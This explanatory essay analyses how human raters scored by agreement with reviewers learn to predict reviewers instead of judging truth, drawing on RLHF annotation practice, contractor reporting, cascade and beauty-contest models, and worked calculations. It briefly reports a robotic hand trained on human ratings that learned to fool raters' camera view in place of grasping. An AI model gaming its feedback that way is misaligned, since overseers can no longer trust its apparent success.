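# When raters predict their reviewers instead of judging what is true

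## How raters come to be scored by people who judge after them

A rater is a person who gives the first judgement on an item, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, whether a post breaks a platform's rules, or which of two chatbot answers is better. Organisations that buy these judgements in bulk want to know which raters to keep, so they commonly have a second person, the reviewer, judge the same items later. The share of items on which the two judgements match is the rater's agreement score. This is different from her accuracy, the share of her judgements that match the truth, which the organisation often cannot observe.

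The two numbers probably rise and fall together most of the time, since a competent reviewer is right more often than wrong. They diverge when the reviewer makes errors that a rater can learn to predict. Suppose a reviewer likes long answers. A rater who has noticed this can raise her agreement score by marking long answers up, whatever she thinks of them. She is then predicting the reviewer's verdict instead of reporting her own judgement. Whether this raises her score depends on how sure she is of her own view and how predictable the reviewer is.

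### What the ratings are for

Chatbot companies employ raters on a large scale. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of human writing. Without further training, it will reproduce whatever that writing contained, including harmful passages. The main remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Coyne (2026) divides into four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. First, raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several raters ranked the same output, the developer then combines their rankings, for instance by majority rule. Next, the developer uses the results to train a reward model, a program that predicts what raters would have preferred by scoring any possible output. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs.

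The reward model scores outputs that no human has looked at, so a habit that raters share can carry over to those outputs. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write a piece of feedback as y = f(H, x, ε), where the rating y depends on the human H, the item x and random noise ε. They add that this is too simple in several ways. The formula has no term for a reviewer. Random noise mostly averages out over many ratings, but a lean towards a reviewer's known taste doesn't, because every rater under that reviewer has a reason to lean the same way. The reward model would then fit the reviewer's taste, and the developer would mistake it for the preferences of many people.

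Some ratings are used only to measure a system. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces a newspaper article in which Google says its raters' scores are one of many aggregated data points on how well its products work and don't directly affect its models. If those raters shared a bias, it would distort Google's estimate of how well its products work but would not directly change the products.

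### Why not score raters on the truth?

Often nobody knows the right answer. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They also describe a robotic hand that researchers trained on human ratings to grasp an object. The raters saw flat renderings of a three-dimensional scene, and the hand learned to place itself in their line of sight to the object, where it looked the same to them as a hand reaching for the object. A reviewer looking at the same flat picture would presumably have agreed with the raters, so agreement would have been high even though the ratings were badly wrong.

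Sometimes the truth is discovered too late to use in scoring raters. For example, people may not learn whether a piece of health advice helped the person who asked until months after the rater has finished the job, if they ever do.

Some questions probably have no true answer apart from somebody's decision. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, in work that OpenAI internally calls Project Lily. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, they judge whether a reply answers the question and whether it overdoes the emojis, the flattery or the patronising tone. They don't grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. OpenAI decides how many emojis are too many.

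Whether a rater is wrong to predict the verdict depends largely on her role. Coyne distinguishes three. She might *extend* the designers' judgement to cases they have no time for, in which case she should answer as she predicts they would, and they may overrule her freely. She might supply *evidence* about something independent of them, such as whether a claim is true or what the public finds offensive. Predicting the designers' answers would spoil that evidence, because they would get their own opinion back and mistake it for a second one. Or she might hold a share of *authority*, as a member of a representative group that has the right to decide how the system behaves. Coyne complains that developers rarely say which role they have in mind.

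Even a rater hired to extend the designers' judgement can go wrong by predicting her reviewer, because the reviewer may be another contractor whose personal quirks are not part of company policy.

Companies don't have the true answers to score raters against, so they compare each rater with a later reviewer or with the consensus of other raters on the same item, or they mix gold questions, whose answers they fixed beforehand, into the ordinary work. Coyne argues that gold answers written by the designers test whether a rater extends the designers' judgement, and that agreement among raters is a sensible check only when they are all aiming at one standard. If their job is to represent a divided public, they should disagree.

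Another weakness of consensus is that it depends on who is in the pool. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared raters who were consistent in applying their own harm judgements with raters who weren't. The more consistent half rated content about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale, and filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. On those prompts, a rater with the same opinion could match or miss the consensus depending on which other raters the company kept.

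Agreement can also determine who becomes a rater. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI reported selecting raters for an earlier data collection by how well they agreed with its researchers' judgements, which filters the opinions in the pool before paid work starts.

### One item, from first label to the next job

In Project Lily, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a rater reads an excerpt from a conversation, summarises what the user was trying to do, then critiques several versions of the reply and rates each from one to seven. OpenAI calls these raters "prompt reviewers", although they are the first people to judge the replies. The rater sees a summary of the user's past dealings with ChatGPT and sometimes a location, but no username. She also has guidelines, which one contractor described as constantly changing and often self-contradictory, Tom's Hardware reported.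 When two guidelines conflict, a rater most needs to know how her reviewer interprets them.

*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) gives the clearest account of what happens next, drawing on internal documents and on contractors from various OpenAI projects. Some contractors review the work of others, partly to find ratings or comments that the rater got from an AI. Reviewers see the rater's written work and are told to watch for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. They may not run detection software, which is unreliable according to the document. They are also told, "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI." The stated reason is that raters who know the clues can hide them.

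The reviewer sees the rater's work, but the rater may see only the outcome. One contractor who admitted using AI showed Cox what the contractor said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, a firm that supplies such contractors, says it removes people immediately when it confirms AI use. The company at the top can see both the rater's work and the reviewer's verdict, but it can't look up the right answer, and neither can the rater or the reviewer.

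Cox's reporting is about catching AI use, and it doesn't show that OpenAI's contractors lose work for disagreeing with a reviewer about the quality of a reply. It does show that a rater can lose income through review without a pay cut, because she can lose the project. Tom's Hardware gives a rate of over $50 an hour for Project Lily, so losing the project is a much bigger loss than the pay for any one item. An honest rater who likes em dashes will probably also stop using them.

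Pay is lower elsewhere. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, reports a median wage of $15 an hour. About two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time without tasks. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a contractor whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, after which work that ran over the limit was unpaid. Time limits may also encourage raters to predict their reviewers' judgments, since checking a date takes minutes and seeing which answer is longer takes a second.

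Research groups can use a more labour-intensive arrangement. For *OSReward* (2026), a dataset of verdicts on how AI agents carried out tasks on a computer, three annotators independently labelled each recorded attempt and wrote their reasoning. Disagreements went to more experienced meta-reviewers, who could read the reasoning as well as the labels. The labelling and checking took six annotators and three meta-reviewers roughly 800 hours of work in total.

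### Conformity, herding and learning

Suppose a user asks when a town's bridge opened. Answer A gives 1932 in one line, and answer B gives 1934 in three paragraphs. The rater vaguely remembers 1932, and her vague memories of this sort are right seven times in ten. Going by her own judgment, she would pick A. She picks B instead, which could have happened in at least three ways.

The rater may know that her reviewer always prefers the longer answer. She reports B even though she still thinks the bridge opened in 1932. This is conformity, because her report shifts towards the verdict she expects without any change in her belief.

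Or the screen may show that two colleagues have already picked B. She reasons that their memories are as good as hers and that two probably outweigh one, so she now thinks 1934 more likely and says so sincerely. This is herding on earlier judgements she can see, and it is a problem because the company learns nothing from her pick about what she herself remembered.

Or she may have learned the answer last week, when she picked A and the reviewer sent the question back with a page from the town archive that gives 1934. She read the page and it convinced her.

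Conformity, herding and learning look the same in the company's records. The rater chose B, and her agreement score went up if the reviewer also chose B. The three differ in what would undo the change in her answer. If the company stops scoring her against this reviewer, she no longer has a reason to conform. If it hides her colleagues' picks, the herding stops. Neither step undoes what she learned from the archive. But the reviewer may have found the page for the wrong bridge, in which case the rater sincerely believes a wrong answer.

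The rule against telling raters why a reviewer suspects them makes it harder for raters to predict the reviewer next time, but it also makes it harder for them to learn from the reviewer's reasons.

### Information cascades

Two papers from 1992 showed that perfectly rational people will herd when each can see what the others chose but not why, even without a score, a reviewer or any wish to fit in.

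*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who choose one after another between two options that are equally likely to be right at the outset. Each person sees all the earlier choices and has a private piece of evidence that is correct with probability p, greater than one half. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) calls the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol. Suppose they are answering the question about the bridge, and each person's evidence is a memory of 1932 or 1934. Ann goes by her own memory. If she picks B, Bob can infer that she remembered 1934. If he remembers 1934 too, he picks B. If he remembers 1932, the two memories cancel and he tosses a coin. Now suppose Carol sees two picks for B. Ann must have remembered 1934, and Bob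 probably did. With p at 0.7, Carol should put the chance that B is right at about 57% even if she remembers 1932. She therefore picks B whatever she remembers, so the fourth person learns nothing from her pick. That leaves the fourth person, and everyone after, in the same position as Carol. This is an information cascade, a state in which a person's choice no longer depends on her own evidence.

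If Ann and Bob split, Carol starts afresh as a new Ann. That can't go on for long. Even with very weak evidence, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is under 0.1%. In a long line, the model gives the chance of ending in the right cascade as

p(p + 1) / 2(1 − p + p²),

which for p = 0.7 comes to about 75%. One rater alone would be right 70% of the time, so the whole queue has added five points. Eleven such raters who couldn't see one another's picks would reach the right majority verdict about 92% of the time.

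*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives a starker example. A hundred people choose between two neighbouring restaurants, and common knowledge puts the odds that restaurant A is better at 51 to 49. Ninety-nine of them have private evidence for B, but the one whose evidence favours A chooses first. The second person's evidence cancels the first's, so she goes by the shared odds and picks A. Everyone behind her follows, although the evidence taken together makes it practically certain that B is better. Had she gone by her own evidence, the third person and everyone after would have chosen B. Banerjee concludes that people who didn't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. This is an argument for blind review, in which one party judges without seeing the other's judgement. Showing people the evidence itself would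 also work. In the 2021 review's version where people see each other's private evidence as well as their choices, the group eventually settles on the right answer.

Unlike a scored rater, the people in these models gain nothing by agreeing. Banerjee contrasts his account with a 1990 model by Scharfstein and Stein, in which people earn rewards for convincing a principal that they are right. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) likewise lists payoff and reputational effects separately from cascades. A rater whose work will be reviewed is closer to the people in Scharfstein and Stein's model, except that the judgement she wants to match doesn't exist yet, so she has to guess it.

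According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, cascades are fragile because they rest on so little evidence that a small public disclosure can overturn them, whereas conformity that rests on sanctions withstands small shocks. If raters have followed one another to the wrong date, showing them all the archive page should correct the error. But raters who chose the long answer to please a reviewer have no reason to change until the reviewer's preference changes.

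Cascades can also run from the rater to the reviewer. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected a paper. It is rational for the referee to lean towards rejecting it too. A reviewer who sees the rater's label before judging is in much the same position. If she leans towards the label, the agreement score rises even though neither of them has learned anything about the bridge.

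When an organisation scores raters by their agreement with people who judge after them, a rising score doesn't show whether the raters' reports are moving towards the truth or only towards the reviewer's opinion. Conformity, herding and learning can all raise agreement. Checking whether the reports are becoming more accurate requires a standard that the reviewer didn't set, or a comparison with raters who had nothing to gain from the reviewer's approval.

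## A worked case of one rater and one reviewer

A rater has to mark a chatbot's answer to a question "accurate" or "inaccurate". After reading it, she assigns probability p to its being accurate. A reviewer later accepts or rejects the same answer, and the company pays her a fixed sum if her mark matches his verdict. Nobody checks whether the answer is accurate, so her belief about it affects her pay only by helping her predict his verdict.

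Two numbers describe him. He accepts accurate answers with probability a₁ and inaccurate ones with probability a₀, and if he is any use at all, a₁ is the larger. Her forecast that he will accept is

q = p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀.

The first term covers answers that are accurate and that he accepts, and the second covers inaccurate ones that he accepts anyway. Marking "accurate" gives her a match with probability q, and marking "inaccurate" gives her one with probability 1 − q. So "accurate" pays better whenever q exceeds 1/2, which happens when

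p > (1/2 − a₀) / (a₁ − a₀).

An honest rater marks whichever answer she thinks is more likely to be true, so her threshold is 1/2. If she predicts the reviewer instead, her answer changes only when the reviewer's error rates move the threshold away from 1/2 and her belief lies between 1/2 and the new threshold.

The same formula appears in machine learning. *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, studies a program that learns from labels, some of which have been flipped at random, at a different rate for each true class. The paper proves that the best rule for predicting these noisy labels differs from the best rule for predicting the true ones only in its cut-off. The cut-off for the noisy labels is the one above, if a₀ is the rate at which negatives are flipped to positives and 1 − a₁ is the rate at which positives are flipped to negatives. A rater who learns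 her job from her reviewer's verdicts is in much the same position as this program.

The two thresholds coincide by definition if a rater's job is to extend the designers' judgement and a designer reviews her. His verdict is then the right answer, so a₁ is 1 and a₀ is 0. Coyne quotes a 2020 project on summaries whose researchers defined the task as producing summaries as good as possible "according to our judgments". The rest of this case assumes that the reviewer can be wrong about what is accurate.

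### A reviewer who errs evenly

Suppose the reviewer accepts 80% of accurate answers and 20% of inaccurate ones, so that he is wrong equally often in both directions. The threshold is (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2), which is 0.5. It stays at 0.5 whenever the two error rates are equal and below one half, because a₀ = 1 − a₁. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) shows a similar result for learning programs. Symmetric noise leaves the best yes/no rule unchanged as long as the error rate is below one half, since the more likely class stays more likely. Because of the reviewer's errors, an honest rater who is right 90% of the time will agree with him on only 74% of answers, but she can't improve on that by changing her marks.

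Suppose the company instead asks her for a probability and deducts from her pay the squared gap between that probability and the outcome, counting an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0. She then loses least, on average, by stating q, her probability that the reviewer will accept, rather than p, her probability that the answer is accurate. When she is 90% sure that an answer is accurate, she should state 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. When she is 99% sure, she should state 79%. However certain she is, she never goes above 80% or below 20%, so the company will think she is unsure. It could correct for this if it knew the reviewer's error rate, but it would need the true answers to measure that rate.

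### A reviewer who likes fluent answers

In this version of the case, the reviewer favors fluent prose. Of the fluent answers, 70% are accurate. The rater's own judgment is right 90% of the time, whether or not the answer is accurate. The reviewer accepts 95% of the accurate fluent answers and 60% of the inaccurate ones, and his mistakes are independent of hers given whether the answer is accurate. The figures are made up, though someone who skims well-written text might plausibly accept answers at similar rates.

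The threshold is (0.5 − 0.6)/(0.95 − 0.6), or about −0.29. A probability can't be negative, so she should never mark a fluent answer "inaccurate". Even if she knows an answer is false, he'll accept it six times in ten.

If she reports honestly, she matches him on 86% of accurate answers, where both are right (0.9 × 0.95) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.05). On inaccurate answers, she matches him 42% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6). Since 70% of the answers are accurate and 30% are inaccurate, her overall agreement score is 72.8%. If she instead marks every fluent answer "accurate" without reading it, she matches him 84.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6). This raises her agreement score by almost 12 points but lowers her accuracy from 90% to 70%.

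The whole difference comes from the 34% of fluent answers that she reads as inaccurate. Since most fluent answers are accurate, she still gives these a 21% chance of being accurate. The reviewer accepts 67% of them, so when she marks one "inaccurate", the reviewer will disagree about two times in three.

A weaker bias wouldn't have this effect on her. If a₁ stays at 95% and the reviewer accepts only 30% of inaccurate fluent answers, the threshold for marking an answer "accurate" is 31%. When she doubts an answer, she puts its chance of being accurate at 21%, so she still marks it "inaccurate". She would switch only if a₀ rose above about 38%. A less certain rater, who puts an answer at 40%, would already mark it "accurate" under the milder bias. A moderate bias therefore changes the marks on answers raters are unsure about, while a strong one can decide every mark. Once a₁ and a₀ are both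 above one half, she marks every answer "accurate" whatever she believes. If both are below one half, she marks every answer "inaccurate", as might happen with a reviewer who rejects most clumsily written answers whether or not they are true.

Suppose the company can establish the truth for some items, through gold questions or spot checks, and gives them a share w of her score. Honesty pays when

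0.900w + 0.728(1 − w) > 0.700w + 0.845(1 − w),

that is, when w is more than about 37%. If every scored item counts the same, more than a third of them have to be checks against the truth. That is a lot for a company that hired reviewers because the truth was hard to get, although it could use fewer checks and make each count for more.

The figure also holds only if she can't recognise the checks. If she can, she'll read those carefully and mark the rest "accurate", which scores 90% on the checks and 84.5% on everything else. That beats honest rating at any weight below 100%.

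How much truth the score needs depends on how well the rater reads:

| Rater's reading is right | Agreement if honest | Agreement if always "accurate" | Truth-based share of the score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67.1% | 84.5% | 64% |
| 90% | 72.8% | 84.5% | 37% |
| 95% | 75.7% | 84.5% | 26% |
| 100% | 78.5% | 84.5% | 17% |

A rater who makes no mistakes scores six points lower than one who rates without reading. Weaker raters need the most checking, and they are presumably the ones a company most wants to keep honest.

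Asking for probabilities helps here. Under the squared-gap rule, the rater states 93% for a fluent answer she reads as accurate and 67% for one she reads as inaccurate. Both are forecasts of the reviewer's verdict and both are above one half, but the company can still see which fluent answers she doubted. Comparisons between fluent and plain answers are less reliable. If the reviewer misjudges accurate and inaccurate plain answers equally often, at the 20% rate used earlier, the rater will state 62% for a plain answer she thinks is 70% likely to be accurate. That is lower than the 67% she states for a fluent answer she thinks is probably inaccurate.

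### Changing what a match pays

The trouble so far comes from paying the rater the same for every match. Natarajan and colleagues show that a program trained on flipped labels can still learn the best rule for the true ones if it weighs its two kinds of mistake differently, and that the right weight depends only on the two flip rates. For the rater, this means she should mark "accurate" only when q exceeds (a₁ + a₀)/2, which for fluent answers is 77.5%. The company can get her to do this by paying about 3.4 times as much for matching a rejection as for matching an acceptance. She would then mark answers she doubts "inaccurate", because the higher pay for those matches would make up for matching less often.

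The reviewer's verdicts still carry information, even though he accepts most false answers. But to use that information, the company must know a₁ and a₀ for fluent answers, and if it knew them, it might do better to talk to the reviewer.

A cruder correction doesn't require them. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) explains that a rule that is best against contaminated labels usually isn't best against the true ones. It reports an exception for the balanced error, which averages the error rates on positives and negatives so that both classes count equally however common they are. The rule with the lowest balanced error on the contaminated labels also has the lowest on the clean ones. A company could therefore compute the rater's agreement separately on the answers that the reviewer accepted and on those that he rejected, and average the two. Someone who marks everything "accurate"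 gets 100% and 0%, an average of 50%. The honest rater gets about 73% and 72%, so her average is much higher.

A balanced score also has drawbacks. It moves the rater's threshold to the share of accurate answers in the batch, here 70%, so she can expect a higher score if she marks "inaccurate" an answer that she thinks is 60% likely to be accurate. It also works only if the reviewer's error rates are steady across the batch. If the company mixes fluent and clumsy answers and computes one balanced score for all of them, the rater can again raise her score by favouring fluency.

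Economists have argued about whether such repairs can work in general. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that when a firm uses subjective evaluations to motivate its workers, they have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion, because the firm has nothing else to check their work against. A firm may do best to give up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that an optimally designed contract would get both effort and truthful reports. The worked case gives some support to each position. Flat pay for matches gives the rater a reason to tell the reviewer what he already thinks. A different schedule of payments makes her honest again, but someone has to know enough about the reviewer to write it.

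### Matching a crowd

Many companies score raters against the consensus of other raters instead of a single reviewer. The best-known analogy is a newspaper competition that Keynes (1936) described in *The general theory of employment, interest and money*. Readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. Choosing the faces you find prettiest would be a mistake, and so would choosing the ones you think most people find prettiest, because the other competitors aren't choosing those either. Competitors end up guessing what average opinion expects average opinion to be. Keynes called this the third degree, and he believed that some people practise the fourth, fifth and higher degrees.

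Keynes was writing about professional investors. He argued that it isn't sensible to pay 25 for an investment you think is worth 30 if you also expect the market to value it at 20 in three months. He imagined a reader objecting that a skilled investor who ignored the game and bought on good long-term forecasts would surely make large profits from the other players. He answered in part that such serious-minded people do exist, and that it makes a vast difference whether they predominate.

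The fluent answers allow a rough calculation of what "predominate" would mean among raters. Suppose a large pool of raters all read as well as our rater and make errors independently. If the others all report honestly, the majority will nearly always be right, so our rater matches it 90% of the time by being honest and 70% by always marking "accurate". If the others all mark every fluent answer "accurate", she matches them 66% of the time by being honest and 100% by doing the same. Each habit therefore sustains itself once enough raters have it. Always marking "accurate" becomes the better way to match the majority once about 44% of the pool does it, even though most raters are still honest. One in ten of the honest raters misreads any given false answer as accurate, which brings the share marking it "accurate" to half the pool.

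Real raters don't make errors independently, and this may matter more than any strategy they use. If most of them believe the same false answer because it is fluently written, the consensus is wrong even though everyone reported honestly.

Keynes's competitors care only about one another. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, built a model of people who also want to be right. Each person chooses a number, and loses by being far from the truth and by being far from what the others choose. The second concern has weight r, between 0 and 1, and the first has weight 1 − r. Everyone sees the same public signal y, and each also has a private signal x that nobody else sees. When everyone does the best they can given what the others are doing, each person chooses

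[αy + β(1 − r)x] / [α + β(1 − r)].

Here α and β are the precisions of the public and private signals, where precision is one divided by the variance of a signal's error. If r is 0, people weight each signal in proportion to its precision, as they should. As r increases, they treat their private signal as if it were less precise than it is.

Suppose raters score answers out of 100. An answer's length and polish suggest a score of 80 to everyone, one rater's careful reading suggests 50, and the two estimates are equally reliable. If she cares only about the truth, she gives the answer 65. She gives it 70 when r is 0.5, 75 when r is 0.8, and about 77 when r is 0.9. Her score rises, though she has learned nothing more about the answer, because the other raters have also seen its length and polish but don't know what her own reading suggested.

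The public cue is informative, and even a rater who wants only to be right gives it half the weight. That is too much if the company plans to average several ratings, because the private errors of different raters tend to cancel, whereas an error in the cue goes into every rating. Morris and Shin work out the weight on private evidence that makes the average most accurate. For five raters and equally precise signals, it is five sixths. If each signal has an error variance of 1, the average then has an expected squared error of 0.17. That error rises to 0.30 if the raters sincerely combine both signals, and to 0.47 if their r is 0.5.

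Morris and Shin found that making the public signal more precise can make people's choices worse, but on this count a company has little reason to withhold shared information from its raters or keep its guidelines vague. The harm occurs only when r is above one half and α is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r)β, so the public signal must be less than one eighth as precise as the private evidence. Svensson's 2006 reply, *Social Value of Public Information: Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*, concludes that their result supports transparency. The worry is more serious if the company uses only the average of a big panel. With r at 0.5 and a very large number of raters, the same model implies that making a shared cue more precise makes the average worse until the cue is half as precise as one rater's own reading.

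People in a laboratory behave roughly like this, but the effect is weaker. *Measuring agents' reaction to private and public information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2013) reports an experiment in which the best choice was a weighted average of the true state and what the participant expected others to do. On average, participants put more weight on the public signal than on the private one, and that weight rose as coordination became more important. It stayed below the theoretical prediction, which indicates that people underestimate how much a public signal tells them about what others believe. If raters are similar, they will drift towards shared cues, but less than the formula predicts.

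### A chain of reviewers

Reviewers often have reviewers of their own. *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) studies traders who each hold an asset for a short time and so care mostly about what the next trader will pay. In the simplest version of the model, where nobody learns anything new along the way, each further step of guessing what the next person expects multiplies the weight on the truth by β/(α + β). If the public and private signals are equally precise, that weight is a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the rest goes on the public signal.

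The polish of the answer discussed earlier suggests a score of 80, but suppose everyone who reads it closely gets 50. A senior reviewer who answers to nobody gives it 65, halfway between the two. The reviewer below wants to match the senior's score. His close reading also gives 50, so he too thinks the truth is about 65. He therefore expects the senior to read the answer at about 65 and to give a score halfway between that and 80, so he gives it 72.5. A rater who wants to match this reviewer gives it about 76, and one more level would bring it to 78. The score ends up near the 80 suggested by the polish, even though every close reading gave 50.

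The exact halving depends on bell-shaped errors. Allen and colleagues note that for some other distributions a single step may not move towards the public signal, although a long enough chain always ends up there if everyone starts from the same prior beliefs. A chain would lose less if each level had more time or better evidence.

With yes/no marks, the collapse can happen in one step. Suppose a senior reviewer has the taste for fluency from the earlier example and accepts 95% of accurate fluent answers and 60% of inaccurate ones. The reviewer below him reads correctly 90% of the time but is scored on matching the senior, so he accepts every fluent answer. The rater below that reviewer therefore faces a₁ and a₀ both equal to 1. She matches him 100% of the time if she accepts everything and 66% if she marks honestly. The truth-based share of her score would have to rise from 37% to 63% for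 honest marking to score higher. If she accepts everything, the company's records show perfect agreement between rater and reviewer and 84.5% between reviewer and senior, even though the rater's and reviewer's marks don't indicate which fluent answers are false.

In this model, it may also be best to put the checks on reviewers, because a gold question given to one reviewer can keep all the raters under him honest. If the company checks the middle reviewer against the truth enough to keep him honest, he errs 10% of the time in each direction. The rater then matches him 82% of the time by being honest and 66% by accepting everything, so she needs no checks of her own.

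The blog post *Why Yes Men* on Overcoming Bias argues that bosses tend to reveal their opinions to subordinates, even though hiding them might produce more independent work. It offers the chain of command as one explanation. A higher boss is likely to judge a boss partly by whether his subordinates agree with him, so he gains by making sure they know what he thinks. He'd rather not be seen doing this, so he also keeps up the appearance of wanting dissent. The post doesn't report any data, but a reviewer whose own standing depends on a high agreement rate with his raters has the same reason to drop hints.

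### Who can see what

A company that wants blind review can hide the verdict from the rater, the rater's mark from the reviewer, or the reviewer's identity from the rater. These measures have quite different effects in the model, though people tend to call them all blinding.

If the rater could see the verdict before marking, she would copy it and score 100%, which hiding it prevents. The Overcoming Bias post argues that a boss should likewise withhold his estimate until the last possible moment, because once he reveals it before the employee starts work, he can no longer reward effort. But the rater can still forecast the verdict. She needs only a rough idea of a₁ and a₀, which she gets from earlier verdicts, and she still accepts every fluent answer and scores 84.5%. Her marks are less accurate than when she could copy. The reviewer judges 78.5% of fluent answers correctly, so copying him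 made 78.5% of her marks correct, while accepting every answer makes 70% correct. The company doesn't lose much by this, because the copied marks only repeated verdicts it already had.

Hiding the rater's mark from the reviewer prevents anchoring, his tendency to go along with a judgement already in front of him. Suppose that when he can see her mark, he adopts it on 30% of answers and judges the others as before. An honest rater's agreement score rises from 72.8% to 81%, and that of a rater who accepts everything rises from 84.5% to 89%, though neither has become more accurate. Hiding the mark removes this extra agreement and stops the reviewer from inheriting the rater's mistakes. But it doesn't make the rater more honest, and may make her less so, because accepting everything raises her score by nearly 12 points when the mark is hidden, compared with 8 when it is visible.

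When reviewers differ, a rater's best strategy can depend on whether she knows which one will review her. Suppose two reviewers share the work equally and both accept 95% of accurate fluent answers, but one accepts 60% of inaccurate ones and the other accepts 10%. If the rater knows who will review her, she accepts everything for the lenient reviewer and reports honestly to the strict one, and her agreement with them averages about 85%. If she doesn't know, she faces an average a₀ of 35%, just under the 38% above which accepting everything would give her more agreement than honest reporting. She would agree with the reviewer 78.8% of the time by reporting honestly and 77% by accepting everything, so she reports honestly to both.

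That works because only one of the reviewers has the quirk. If both accept 60% of false but fluent answers, the average is also 60%, and she has nothing to gain from honesty whether or not she knows who is reviewing her. It would also stop working if she could guess the reviewer from the time of day or the wording of the comments.

### What the rater has to know and care about

This happens only if the rater can learn the reviewer's bias, which she can do without knowing the truth about any answer. The reviewer overrules 67% of her "inaccurate" marks on fluent answers, whereas an unbiased reviewer who read as well as she does would overrule about 26%. She makes 20 such marks in about 60 fluent answers, and can expect about 13 reversals from the biased reviewer, compared with 5 from an unbiased one. She could notice this within days if she sees individual verdicts, but it would take much longer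 if the company shows her only a monthly total.

She can't tell from the reversals whether he likes fluency or she reads badly. A modest rater may conclude that she reads badly and start believing the fluent answers. She would then be giving her honest opinion, but her marks would be the same as those of a cynic who knowingly predicts the reviewer.

Selecting raters by agreement can make the pool drift even if no rater learns anything. When OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model, it set a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with its researchers, as Coyne reports. This was a reasonable test because the researchers' judgement was the standard. If the same cut-off were applied to agreement with the fluency-loving reviewer, on fluent answers alone, the honest rater who is right 90% of the time would fail with 72.8% agreement, while someone who doesn't read the answers at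 all would pass with 84.5%.

The rater must also care about the score, and how much she drifts depends on how it affects her. If she earns something for each match, she has a reason to switch a mark whenever that makes a match more likely. If she only needs a score above 75% to keep her job, she can get it by switching about one in five of the marks on answers she reads as inaccurate. Her accuracy then falls from 90% to about 86%, and she has no reason to switch more.

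The rater may also dislike reporting something she doesn't believe. When she thinks a fluent answer is false, calling it accurate raises her chance of matching the reviewer from 33% to 67%. If a match is worth ten cents, she gains 3.4 cents on average, so she will stay honest if she would give up more than that to avoid calling a false answer accurate. With a reviewer who accepts everything, she would gain the full ten cents. Many people would probably turn down such sums if they thought about each answer separately. This is less certain for a rater paid by the item, since accepting everything also saves her the reading.

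The most doubtful assumption seems to be that the rater and the reviewer make independent mistakes, because the same prose may charm them both. If their mistakes overlap as much as the figures allow, honest rating reaches an agreement score of 81.5%, and the truth-based share the reviewer needs drops from 37% to 13%. Accepting everything still scores higher, at 84.5%.

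## AI annotators and content moderators marked by quality reviewers

The rater in the worked case had one reviewer and many chances to learn what he preferred. People who label data for AI developers or moderate posts for social media companies often answer to several reviewers, under rules that keep changing, and may never find out why a reviewer disagreed with them.

### Labellers chosen for agreeing with researchers

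In OpenAI's early RLHF projects, the researchers did much of the checking themselves. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, had labellers choose the better of two summaries and compared some of these choices with the researchers' own. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, so a labeller who disagreed with a researcher on a quarter of the pairs was probably doing as well as a second researcher would have.

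OpenAI screened labellers for InstructGPT partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, report that the screened labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while a second group, from the same vendors but without the screening test, agreed 77% of the time. Screening may have brought the first group closer to the researchers, as OpenAI intended, but it doesn't seem to have made them agree more with one another.

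Anthropic took a different approach that year. Bai and colleagues (2022) let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and Coyne quotes them as saying that they "did not filter workers based on agreement". They chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and banned only a few whose data was very poor. They hoped that varied data from a crowd would be about as good value as a smaller, more closely checked set. Their researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The lack of a filter may not explain the difference from OpenAI's 77%, because choosing between replies in an open-ended conversation is a different task from choosing between summaries. An agreement rate of 63% also isn't necessarily bad if the aim was to find out what the crowd thought.

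An applicant taking a screening test has one chance to guess what the researchers want. If she is hired and her work is reviewed for months, she has many more chances to learn what they want, and she also has a job to lose.

### Reviewers at the data vendors

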